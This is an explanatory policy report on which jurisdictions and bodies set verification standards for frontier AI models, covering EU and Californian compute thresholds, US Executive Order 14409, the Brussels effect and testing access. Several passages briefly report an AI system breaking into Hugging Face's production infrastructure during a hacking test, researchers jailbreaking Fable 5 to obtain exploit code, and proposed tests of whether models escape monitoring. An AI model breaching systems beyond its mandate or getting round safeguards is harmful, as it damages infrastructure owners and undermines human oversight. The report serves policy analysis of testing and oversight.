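# Which jurisdiction sets verification standards for frontier AI models

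## What a verification standard decides

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, such as Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's GPT models. A model that writes good software may also help an attacker break into a network, and one that explains biology well may help a novice work with a pathogen. Nobody can determine these abilities from a model's design alone, so someone has to test for them. Verification means checking a claim about a model, or about its developer's safeguards, against evidence. A verification standard is a shared rule that specifies which models to check, what testers measure and how, what result is good enough, who does the checking, and what happens afterwards.

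No global authority sets verification standards for frontier AI models. The European Union has a law that classifies models by capability, California has its own law, the United States government runs tests, and developers publish rules for themselves. A jurisdiction (a country, state or bloc that can make laws) may set one part of a standard while a company or technical committee sets the rest.

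### Tests, proofs and treaty inspections

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and it need not have a pass mark. In an example from a technical report on capability assessments by the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI companies, testers ask novices to simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. Suppose 20% of novices succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it. That result is useful, but to verify anything with it, someone must compare it with a claim, such as that the model gives novices no significant help, and have a rule for what counts as significant.

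Mathematics allows a much stronger kind of checking. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, describes an unreleased OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science and supplied proofs that a computer can check. Anyone can download those proofs and confirm them in minutes. A proof checker can confirm that an exactly specified statement holds in every case it covers. The claim "This model will not help with a biological weapon" has no such specification, and testers can try only some of the endless prompts a user might type. Verifying a model therefore yields evidence of varying strength, and finding no problems means little if the testers did not look hard.

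Arms-control specialists also use "verification" to mean checking that a state complies with a treaty. For AI, that would largely mean monitoring chips and data centres. In this report, a verification standard concerns a model and the company behind it, rather than a government's conduct.

### Six choices

A verification standard has to specify which models it covers, what testers measure, how they run the test, what the pass mark is, who checks and with what access, and what happens if a model fails. If it leaves any of these open, someone else will decide, usually the developer.

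Coverage can depend on the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, a test score or an official's decision. The arithmetic in the worked example below shows how much depends on coverage.

Jurisdictions already differ on what to measure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that every US bill it examined covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and serious crimes that an AI commits largely without human direction. Most of the bills also cover loss of human control over an AI system. The EU's list is broader and includes harms to society, such as large-scale manipulation and rights violations, so a developer could satisfy every US list without testing for manipulation.

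A model's score depends on how the test is run, including which tools the model has, how many attempts it gets, and whether testers have switched off its safeguards. The timing of the test also matters. Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI testing centre, compares current frontier evaluation to testing a silicon wafer at the end of the production line, where the maker learns that it failed but not at which step. He would put evaluation teams alongside the engineers and publish the tests. He answers the objection that published tests show an adversary what to evade by saying that the algorithms protecting US federal systems are public and that people trust them for that reason. The analogy holds only in part, because a good cipher stays secure when opponents read its design, while a developer can train a model on published test questions so that the score no longer measures ability.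 Publishing the method but withholding the questions would avoid most of this problem.

A pass mark is incomplete unless the standard sets a burden of proof as well as a threshold. In the novice example, if each group had fifty people, the 95% confidence interval for the model's ten-percentage-point increase in success would run from about minus 7 to plus 27 points. The model would pass under a rule that stops it only when testers have shown that it helps, but it would fail on the same data under a rule that makes the developer show that the help is below fifteen points.

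Access decides what a checker can find, and separate terms decide how much of that it can disclose. METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI models, had deep access to Anthropic for a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Anthropic's reason was that the material could accelerate other developers, which is a fair concern that every frontier developer will share. But readers have to rely on METR's judgement, with little means of redoing the analysis. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier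 labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. This would let evaluators see more, but would not by itself let them publish more.

The consequences of failing a verification standard range from none, through publicity and fines, to a ban on release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is towards the lighter end. According to the official digest in Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties for breaches. The Act does not set a test score that would bar a model from release.

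### Who holds which choice

Five kinds of organization take part in verification. Regulators, such as the European Commission, apply and enforce the law. Government testing institutes examine models directly. The American institute, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), changed its name to CAISSI in autumn 2026. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), write technical documents by agreed procedures. Company groups, such as the Frontier Model Forum, work out shared practices for developers. Outside auditors and evaluators, such as METR, check companies' claims.

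*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) divides this work among several groups. Governments and multilateral organisations make the law. Standards organisations write the standards and the assessment procedures. Academics, researchers and industry build the tools and metrics, and developers and auditors run certification. Agarwal and Nene applied the framework to fairness and incident reporting, not to frontier models, and even there they found layers missing. For example, a law may require a fairness assessment without specifying a method for it.

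The layers are even less developed for frontier models, and SB 53 shows who makes the decisions they leave open. The legislature decided which models the Act covers. The developer decides how much capability is too much, because the Act requires it to describe how it "defines thresholds" for catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The developer must also describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice, so a document from ISO or an industry group can become part of its framework. Outside evaluators work on terms they agree with the developer, and the Attorney General enforces the penalty.

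The same model may also come under Executive Order 14409, a US presidential order of June 2026 with a classified cyber-capability threshold, and under EU law if the developer offers it in Europe. The question of who sets the standard can therefore have five or six correct answers for one model, so it is more useful to ask whose choice is binding. If a legislature decides which companies must write a rule but lets each company set its own pass mark, the company decides what the rule requires.

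Proposals for new regimes tend to leave the same things vague. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an OpenAI policy proposal, found that the proposal described how it would override other laws in far more detail than it described measurement methods, threshold definitions or the institutions that would do the assessing. The critique noted that policymakers would have to develop much of these themselves.

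### Coverage by training compute

The commonest way to decide coverage is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. (The usual abbreviation, FLOPs, also serves for operations per second, a measure of a chip's speed. The thresholds here are totals.) For models of the usual design a rule of thumb gives a rough figure:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model that it uses for each token, or fragment of text. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. D is the number of tokens in the training data. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to see how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of six.

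Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵, operations.

This model's training compute is well above the EU's threshold but little more than a third of California's. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, training compute above 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, consolidated text of 27 July 2026). That places it in the category of models with systemic risk, which carries extra duties. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025).

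California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. The formula above covers only the initial training on text. Another 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations spent on those later stages would bring the example model up to California's threshold.

| | EU AI Act, Article 51 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
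| What counts | Cumulative compute used for training | The original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
| Effect of crossing it | A presumption, which the developer may contest | The model is a frontier model; the duty to publish a framework also requires annual revenue above $500 million |
| Models below it | The Commission can still designate them | Outside the definition |
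| Who can move it | The Commission, by delegated act | The legislature |

The American threshold, which CSIS traces to an executive order by President Biden, is ten times the EU's. The legal form of the two thresholds may matter more than this gap. A developer above the EU threshold can argue for an exemption with evidence about what its model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also bring in a model below the threshold after weighing the criteria in an annex to the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces these criteria, which begin with the number of parameters, the data and the training compute. In California, the threshold itself defines which models are covered. A California Legislature analysis of the bill says the state's Department of Technology is to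 advise on redefining its scope from 2027, but the department cannot change the scope itself.

In December 2026 Anthropic published figures that cast doubt on California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, states that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarises the statement. "Most" allows for exceptions, and one commenter in a forum discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) inferred that Anthropic's largest models may well exceed the threshold. The same commenter had earlier put the company's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but now thinks several of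 them fell below 10²⁶. Developers usually keep these figures secret, so even a careful outsider could place a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone will miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that reliance on this threshold had left an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. By Taylor's account, a system using OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production infrastructure during a test of the system's hacking ability. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to burden Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That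 counts somewhat in the proposal's favour, although the claim of superior efficiency also promotes the company.

How long a lower compute threshold stays useful depends on how fast training methods improve. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, 10²⁵ operations can produce a model with abilities that previously took 10²⁶. Lowering the threshold tenfold would correct for this, but another tenfold gain would undo the correction. Each reduction also covers more models that pose no special danger. The EU's drafters expected some of this, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls for adjusting the threshold over time and supplementing it with capability benchmarks.

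### What a capability threshold needs

One suggested replacement for training compute is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers use it to compare models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who thought loss was much better than compute alone because it reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations misses.

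Kaplan objects that pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything done to a model afterwards. Three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. The comparison between companies is rough because they measure loss on different text and the test set-ups varied. The Sonnet comparison is stronger evidence, and it is enough to show that a limit on loss would miss real gains. Kaplan adds that such a limit could push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

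The remaining option is to measure capability directly, which most people wanted compute to stand in for, but this takes far more specification. Article 51 already has a capability criterion, to be judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", but sets no score. A working threshold would need a defined ability, a specific test, a rule for how hard testers must try to draw the ability out, and a pass mark with a burden of proof. It would also need a revision date, because a test that every new model passes can no longer distinguish between them. Kaplan's own proposal combines tests of final capability, tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building its successors. It also gives independent evaluators access to developers' internal processes.

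A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, but can test for an ability only once there is a model, even a half-trained one. A rule based purely on capability would need some way to identify which developers must take the test. Compute will probably remain as a simple first filter with a low threshold, while capability tests decide which models carry the heavier duties. That would give the people who write the tests much of the power to decide which models the law covers, because a legislature can write a threshold of 10²⁶ operations into a statute without help but cannot write a biology test.

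## How one jurisdiction's standard comes to be used in others

A government that has written a good biology test still has to get foreign companies and other governments to use it. People say that a jurisdiction "sets" a standard when it writes one first, when others copy it, or when it can enforce it. A jurisdiction can do any one of these without the others. The EU passed the first comprehensive AI law, but in June 2026 the United States cut off two Anthropic models worldwide without having published a standard for them to meet. Other jurisdictions have copied the EU most clearly in data protection, where its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) inspired a Californian privacy law in 2018 and a Brazilian one in 2020 (Crum, 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*).

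### Standards as a coordination game

Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argued that states agreed they needed common rules for communications but disagreed about whose rules to use. They fought over which point to choose on the "Pareto frontier", the set of outcomes where no state can do better without another doing worse. Krasner contrasted this with market failure, where every state would gain from a common rule but each is tempted to cheat, which is often the starting point for theories of international cooperation.

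Suppose states A and B test frontier models differently. A common test would save developers money and let each regulator interpret the other's results. But each state would prefer its own test, because its companies already know it and its testers helped write it. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with A's listed first.

| | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's standard | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
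| A uses B's standard | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

(In the lower left cell each state adopts the other's standard. That would be odd, and they would still have different tests.)

A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. If both states use A's standard, switching alone would cut A's payoff from 3 to 1 and B's from 2 to 1, so neither switches. The same reasoning holds if both use B's. Keeping separate standards is not an equilibrium, since either state could get 2 instead of 1 by adopting the other's standard.

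The table gives no reason to expect one of the two equilibria over the other, and the states can do badly if both hold out for their own standards. Suppose A insists on its own standard with probability *p*. B then expects 1 + *p* from giving way and 3 − 2*p* from insisting, and these are equal when *p* is 2/3. By symmetry, there is a third equilibrium in which each state insists two times out of three. They then end up with different standards five times in nine and average about 1.67 each, less than the 2 either would get by giving way to a state that insists.

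A jurisdiction can get others to adopt its standard by committing to it first. If A commits before B chooses, B follows because its payoff is 2 if it adopts A's standard and 1 if it doesn't. The commitment has to be hard to undo, such as a statute that companies have already spent money complying with, rather than a draft.

Being able to refuse another jurisdiction's standard at little loss is a stronger advantage than writing a standard first. Suppose A has so many developers, or so large a home market, that keeping a separate standard is worth 2.5 to it instead of 1, while B still gets 1. A will not accept B's standard, because that would give it only 2. B knows this and adopts A's standard, even if B wrote its own first. If refusing is worth 2.5 to both, they keep separate standards and developers take two tests.

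The real cases in Krasner's study follow roughly this pattern. No state could settle the allocation of radio spectrum alone, so states built common rules, which they changed as power shifted. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing, power was lopsided and states disagreed on basic principles, and no common regime formed. Side payments would complicate the pattern. If B can offer trade concessions in return for its preferred test, the two states have reason to choose whichever test creates more value in total, and power mainly affects the size of the concessions.

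States that build frontier models lose the least by refusing another jurisdiction's standard. Christoph (2026) similarly argues in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that countries that import AI have good reason to accept European compliance documents, while those with industrial ambitions may prefer their own system even if it costs more.

### The Brussels effect

Companies can also carry a rule abroad without any foreign government agreeing to it. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) describes how EU regulations become entrenched in other markets without international institutions or other nations' cooperation. In the de facto version, a company that must follow EU rules in Europe follows them everywhere because that is easier. In the de jure version, foreign governments pass similar laws, sometimes because companies that already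 comply lobby for them.

Bradford (2021) set out five conditions in a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, all of which a jurisdiction must meet. It needs a large consumer market, the regulatory capacity to make rules work, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere, and it must be costly for companies to make different versions for different markets.

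Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied this theory to the draft AI Act and thought both versions of the effect were likely for parts of it. They were most confident about products the draft classed as high-risk, such as medical devices. The draft had no special duties for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products, but they still thought an effect was possible there because developers might want products built on their models to meet EU rules by default. The final Act does place duties on such models, so it is a more direct test of the theory.

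The market-size condition has held up well so far. Europe is the world's largest importer of digital services, according to the Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets*, and developers have mostly stayed. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the research centre GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. The main cause was data protection law, and the report found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model from either market. But the data stop before August 2026, when the Commission could begin enforcing the Act's duties on general-purpose models, so the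 threat of penalties had not yet forced developers to choose between complying and leaving.

The EU is weaker on regulatory capacity. *Even Giants*, a paper on the politics of market regulation, defines this as the ability to "formulate, monitor, and enforce" domestic market rules, and argues that a big market has little influence abroad without it. Siegmann and Anderljung rated the EU's capacity as high. That was reasonable for regulation in general, but testing a frontier model takes specialist staff and access to the model. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), an article from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA spent weeks petitioning Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on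 1 June that the company was about to agree.

The Commission's legal position then improved on 2 August, when it gained the power to demand access to models and compel developers to reduce risks, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. By September ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Yet TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for these rules, had started with 36 people. Nobody had said which version of Mythos 5 ENISA was testing, and it was unclear what would happen if the agency found a serious problem. Gaining access to models is real progress since the spring, but the EU is still building the ability to do much with that access.

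Even a rule that looks strict changes what companies do abroad only if it requires more than they already do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a report from Oxford, compared companies' published documents with a draft of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act. For most of the safety and security measures it examined, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. That may help explain why, as TechInformed reported, most of the largest developers signed the Code in August 2025 despite their misgivings. A signatory that follows the Code worldwide may just be continuing practices that the EU copied from the companies. The Code could still hold companies to practices they might otherwise drop under competitive pressure, but signatures alone are poor evidence of that.

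A developer cannot escape the EU AI Act by moving its laboratory from California to Singapore. The Act binds any provider whose models reach users in the bloc, as Nagrath (2026) complains in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, and consumers do not move to escape a regulation. But a developer can withhold a model from Europe. In April 2026 Anthropic offered an early version of Mythos only to selected partners. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Code, which Anthropic had signed, covers risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. The EU would have less power over a company that had neither signed the Code nor released anything in Europe. This is a particular problem for verification, because developers are most likely to restrict the models with the most dangerous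 abilities.

Bradford says the last condition, the difficulty of splitting a product by market, matters most in her theory. The obstacle may be legal (a global merger cannot go ahead one country at a time), technical or economic. Siegmann and Anderljung expected high costs where a developer would have to fork a product early and maintain two versions.

Developers are unlikely to pay for a second large training run just for Europe, and a test of what a set of weights can do gives the same result in any country. Filters, features and terms of access are much easier to vary. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, sold to different customers. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes US firms that responded to earlier EU platform rules by changing only their European services. European requirements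 for testing and documenting a model's abilities therefore have a fair chance of spreading, while those on how a chatbot behaves towards its users could easily stay limited to Europe.

The broadest evidence so far concerns companies in general. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, in which 47% of the firms that cited the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. The foundation called the effect visible but "not yet broad-based". A firm can cite the Act without changing any product because of it, and may cite it simply because it sells in Europe. The figure also provides little evidence about the few companies that train frontier models.

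Crum doubts that the Brussels effect is the right theory for AI. The GDPR dealt with fairly well-understood harms, whereas regulators are still unsure what AI's risks are or which remedies work. He finds the Act procedural and open-ended, and expects regulators to watch one another and borrow selectively, with the EU learning from others as much as they learn from it. This seems more accurate for evaluation methods, since no regulator yet has a biology test good enough for the rest to copy unchanged. Crum's account is less useful on enforcement, because a regulator can learn a great deal from its peers and still have no means of making a foreign developer take the test.

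Christoph suggests that borrowing would be easier if every evaluation report listed the model version, the testers' access, the methods they used to draw out the model's abilities, the statistical tests and the dangers they covered. An Australian regulator could then apply its own pass mark to a test carried out for the EU. Other jurisdictions could therefore adopt the EU's reporting format without adopting its judgement about acceptable risk.

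### Who does well inside standards bodies

Much of the technical detail in product regulation comes from private organizations. Two of them, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), produce 85% of international product standards. Büthe and Mattli found in *The New Global Rulers* that a country's influence in these two organizations depends on whether its own standards bodies can pass on timely information and present a single position, rather than on its economic power.

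To influence an international standard, a country's experts need to hear about it while the draft is still easy to change, and to settle their own disagreements before the international meeting. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), two researchers' summary of their own work in The Regulatory Review, draws on surveys of more than two thousand firms and over two hundred interviews. It reports that European institutions tended to win on product standards and American ones on financial reporting, the areas for which each was well organized.

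This is in tension with Krasner's emphasis on national power, but the coordination game suggests how both could be right. Once everyone accepts one organization's standards, every country is worse off going it alone. A large state then loses its main advantage, and the remaining advantage comes from arriving early with an agreed draft.

Frontier AI does not yet have an organization with such authority, so the theory applies only in part, but the competition to set standards early has already begun. After the June 2026 shutdown, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The proposed score depends on how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. *Anthropic's AI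 models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the companies also plan a shared playbook for responding. If ISO later takes up the subject, European delegates could be commenting on a method that American companies have used for years.

### A model served from one country

Some models stay under their developer's control, and users reach them over the internet. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the best real example of how one country's rule can affect all users of such models. Anthropic released them on 9 June 2026, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.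 Bradford describes this kind of technical indivisibility, but in this case it spread an American rule rather than a European one.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because the United States would probably not pass stricter laws than the EU. They were right about legislation, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that the government needed no new law. The most likely legal basis for the directive is a 2018 act that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department has often used this power to control chip exports, though never as broadly as in this directive.

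The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government did not publish its order or its reasons, so outsiders had no standard by which to judge either side. The order came even though the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had both taken part in thousands of hours of adversarial testing before launch, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, according to Quartz (2026).

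The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic also promised to give the government access to its most capable models and their safeguards before broad release.

The state where the developer operates can insist on a test before anyone uses the model, whether or not it has a written standard. An importing state can insist on a test only before its own residents use it. A refusal by Brussels therefore keeps a model from Europeans, while a refusal by Washington may keep it from everyone. The importing state's power is still useful if its market is as large as the EU's, but a developer could leave a small country and lose little. The importer also needs the home state's permission to run its test. Under the June order, a European official would have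 been denied access like other foreign nationals, and CEPS points out that Europe had no say in the shutdown.

### A model that anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, take away most of this power. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful one in January 2025, Italy banned its app within 72 hours, but people could still download the weights, including from Hugging Face. CEPS counts investigations in 13 jurisdictions and says they show how hard it is to enforce such rules abroad.

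On paper, EU law covers this case. An open-weight model loses its exemptions if it counts as a model with systemic risk, and a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. But the representative has no control over copies on other people's computers. The only moment when a state can insist on a test before all use is before publication, and the state best placed to do so is the one where the developer works. (A state that controls the chips used for training may have some leverage too.)

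After a model is published, governments can still make companies, public agencies and cloud providers wait for a test before using it. CEPS would also place duties on GitHub and Hugging Face, where most people get model files. This would probably reach most ordinary users, but it would do less to stop attackers, who are the main reason for the test and can find a copy on a mirror site or file-sharing network.

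An open-weight release also needs a different test. Someone with the weights can remove the safeguards, so a result like the 99% figure for Fable 5's new filter would mean very little. Testers would need to measure what the model can do without its safeguards and after further training by someone who means harm. They would need to get this right before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterward.

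CEPS estimates that open-weight models match a frontier capability about six months after it first appears. It cites the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on which answer they prefer and the best closed model leads the best open one by only 3.3%. These votes are a poor guide to hacking ability, so the six months is a rough guess. If it is roughly right, a mandatory test that applied only to closed models would give defenders a few months to fix their systems. Most strong open-weight models come from American and Chinese laboratories, so testing them before release would require the US and China each to mandate it. The EU has more detailed rules than either country but cannot make them require such a test.

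## United States executive action and classified tests

The United States could require tests of all models its developers build, including open-weight ones, before anyone else can access them. Congress has not passed a law requiring this. The executive branch has instead asked developers to show it their models early, and in June 2026 it used export controls to force two models off the market.

Early access to a model gives a government considerable influence over testing. Otherwise, the developer chooses what to test and announces the results at launch, when it is too late for anyone to ask for changes. A government that has the model a month earlier can run its own tests while the developer still has time to change the safeguards or the list of customers. None of this requires a published standard, and the US government has mostly worked without one.

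### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The institute could not compel anyone to hand over a model. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give it their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. The much larger 2026 scheme has the same two gaps.

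President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but the institute continued to operate. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". The Congressional Research Service describes an accompanying policy shift away from concerns such as whether models act on human values and towards security concerns such as cyberattacks.

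The centre then went through several leaders in a few months. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, as Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported. In the autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ("Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.)

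### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Trump began his term promising to free AI from government constraints, but by May 2026 his White House was preparing to screen the most powerful models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the reversal to a new class of models, starting with Anthropic's Mythos, that find security flaws very quickly and precisely. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

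The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials sixty days to produce a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for reviewing models that exceed the benchmark's threshold. The Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) share the job. The Commerce Department, through NIST's director, is only one of the parties they must consult. The order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI had been testing models for the government.

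The director of the NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. A practical argument for choosing the NSA is that it knows far more than NIST about breaking into well-defended networks. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold even if it could help someone make a pathogen.

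Developers of covered models can give the government access for up to thirty days before they release the model to "other trusted partners". These partners are companies that the government helps to select, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and they can use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before the public gets it. Press accounts often describe the period as thirty days before public release, but the order counts back from the release to partners. It sets no limit on how long partners can have the model before the public does, so if they had it for six weeks, the public could get it about ten weeks after the government did.

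The Congressional Research Service notes that the review gives agencies time to probe models for offensive as well as defensive uses. Three days after the order, a presidential memorandum directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that finds a model unusually good at hacking therefore has reasons both to delay its release and to start using it. The order calls for "appropriate" restrictions on use and disclosure but does not define them.

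Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so no official can cite the section as grounds for blocking a release. However, this disclaimer applies only to Section 3, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. If a review ran to forty-five days, the developer could not sue to enforce the thirty-day limit and could only release the model anyway and see how the government reacted.

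### A framework that nobody may copy

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, White House staff went through the final text with a wider group of companies. Fortune (2026) reported that those companies agreed to the arrangement. The companies could not scan or photograph the document, so they now rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a 9 September article on incident reporting.

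Outsiders know about the contents mostly from people who attended those meetings or heard about them. The table compares the order with the framework as Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026) describes it.

| Part of the standard | Executive Order 14409 | Framework, as Axios reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks; neither term has a clear definition |
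| What testers measure | Advanced cyber capabilities | National security risks, in general terms |
| Conditions of the test | Up to 30 days' access before trusted partners | Secure storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access |
| Pass mark for release | None | None reported |
| Who checks | The NSA's director designates covered models | Officials from several parts of the administration |
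| Consequence of a bad result | None; the section grants no licensing power | None reported |

The last column describes a wider and vaguer group of models than the order does. A developer whose model is excellent at biology but only fair at hacking could reasonably conclude that the framework covers the model but the order does not. One of the people who spoke to Axios in September said the definition amounted to the government telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they were making one.

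A model with a high score on the NSA's benchmark enters the review, but no known rule determines how it leaves the review. In May, before Trump signed the order, Jain, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told CIO Dive he could not tell whether the government would try to block a model that tests showed to be a security risk or would insist on fixes first. Nothing in the order or in reporting on the framework resolves this.

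Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, so that reviewers would test roughly what customers will get, including safeguards, and wouldn't spend a month on a version the developer was about to change. Jake Taylor objects to testing at the end of the production line because by then a developer can add a filter or restrict access much more easily than it can retrain the model.

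The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report incidents in which an unreleased model causes harm. This gap is notable after the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but not to the public.

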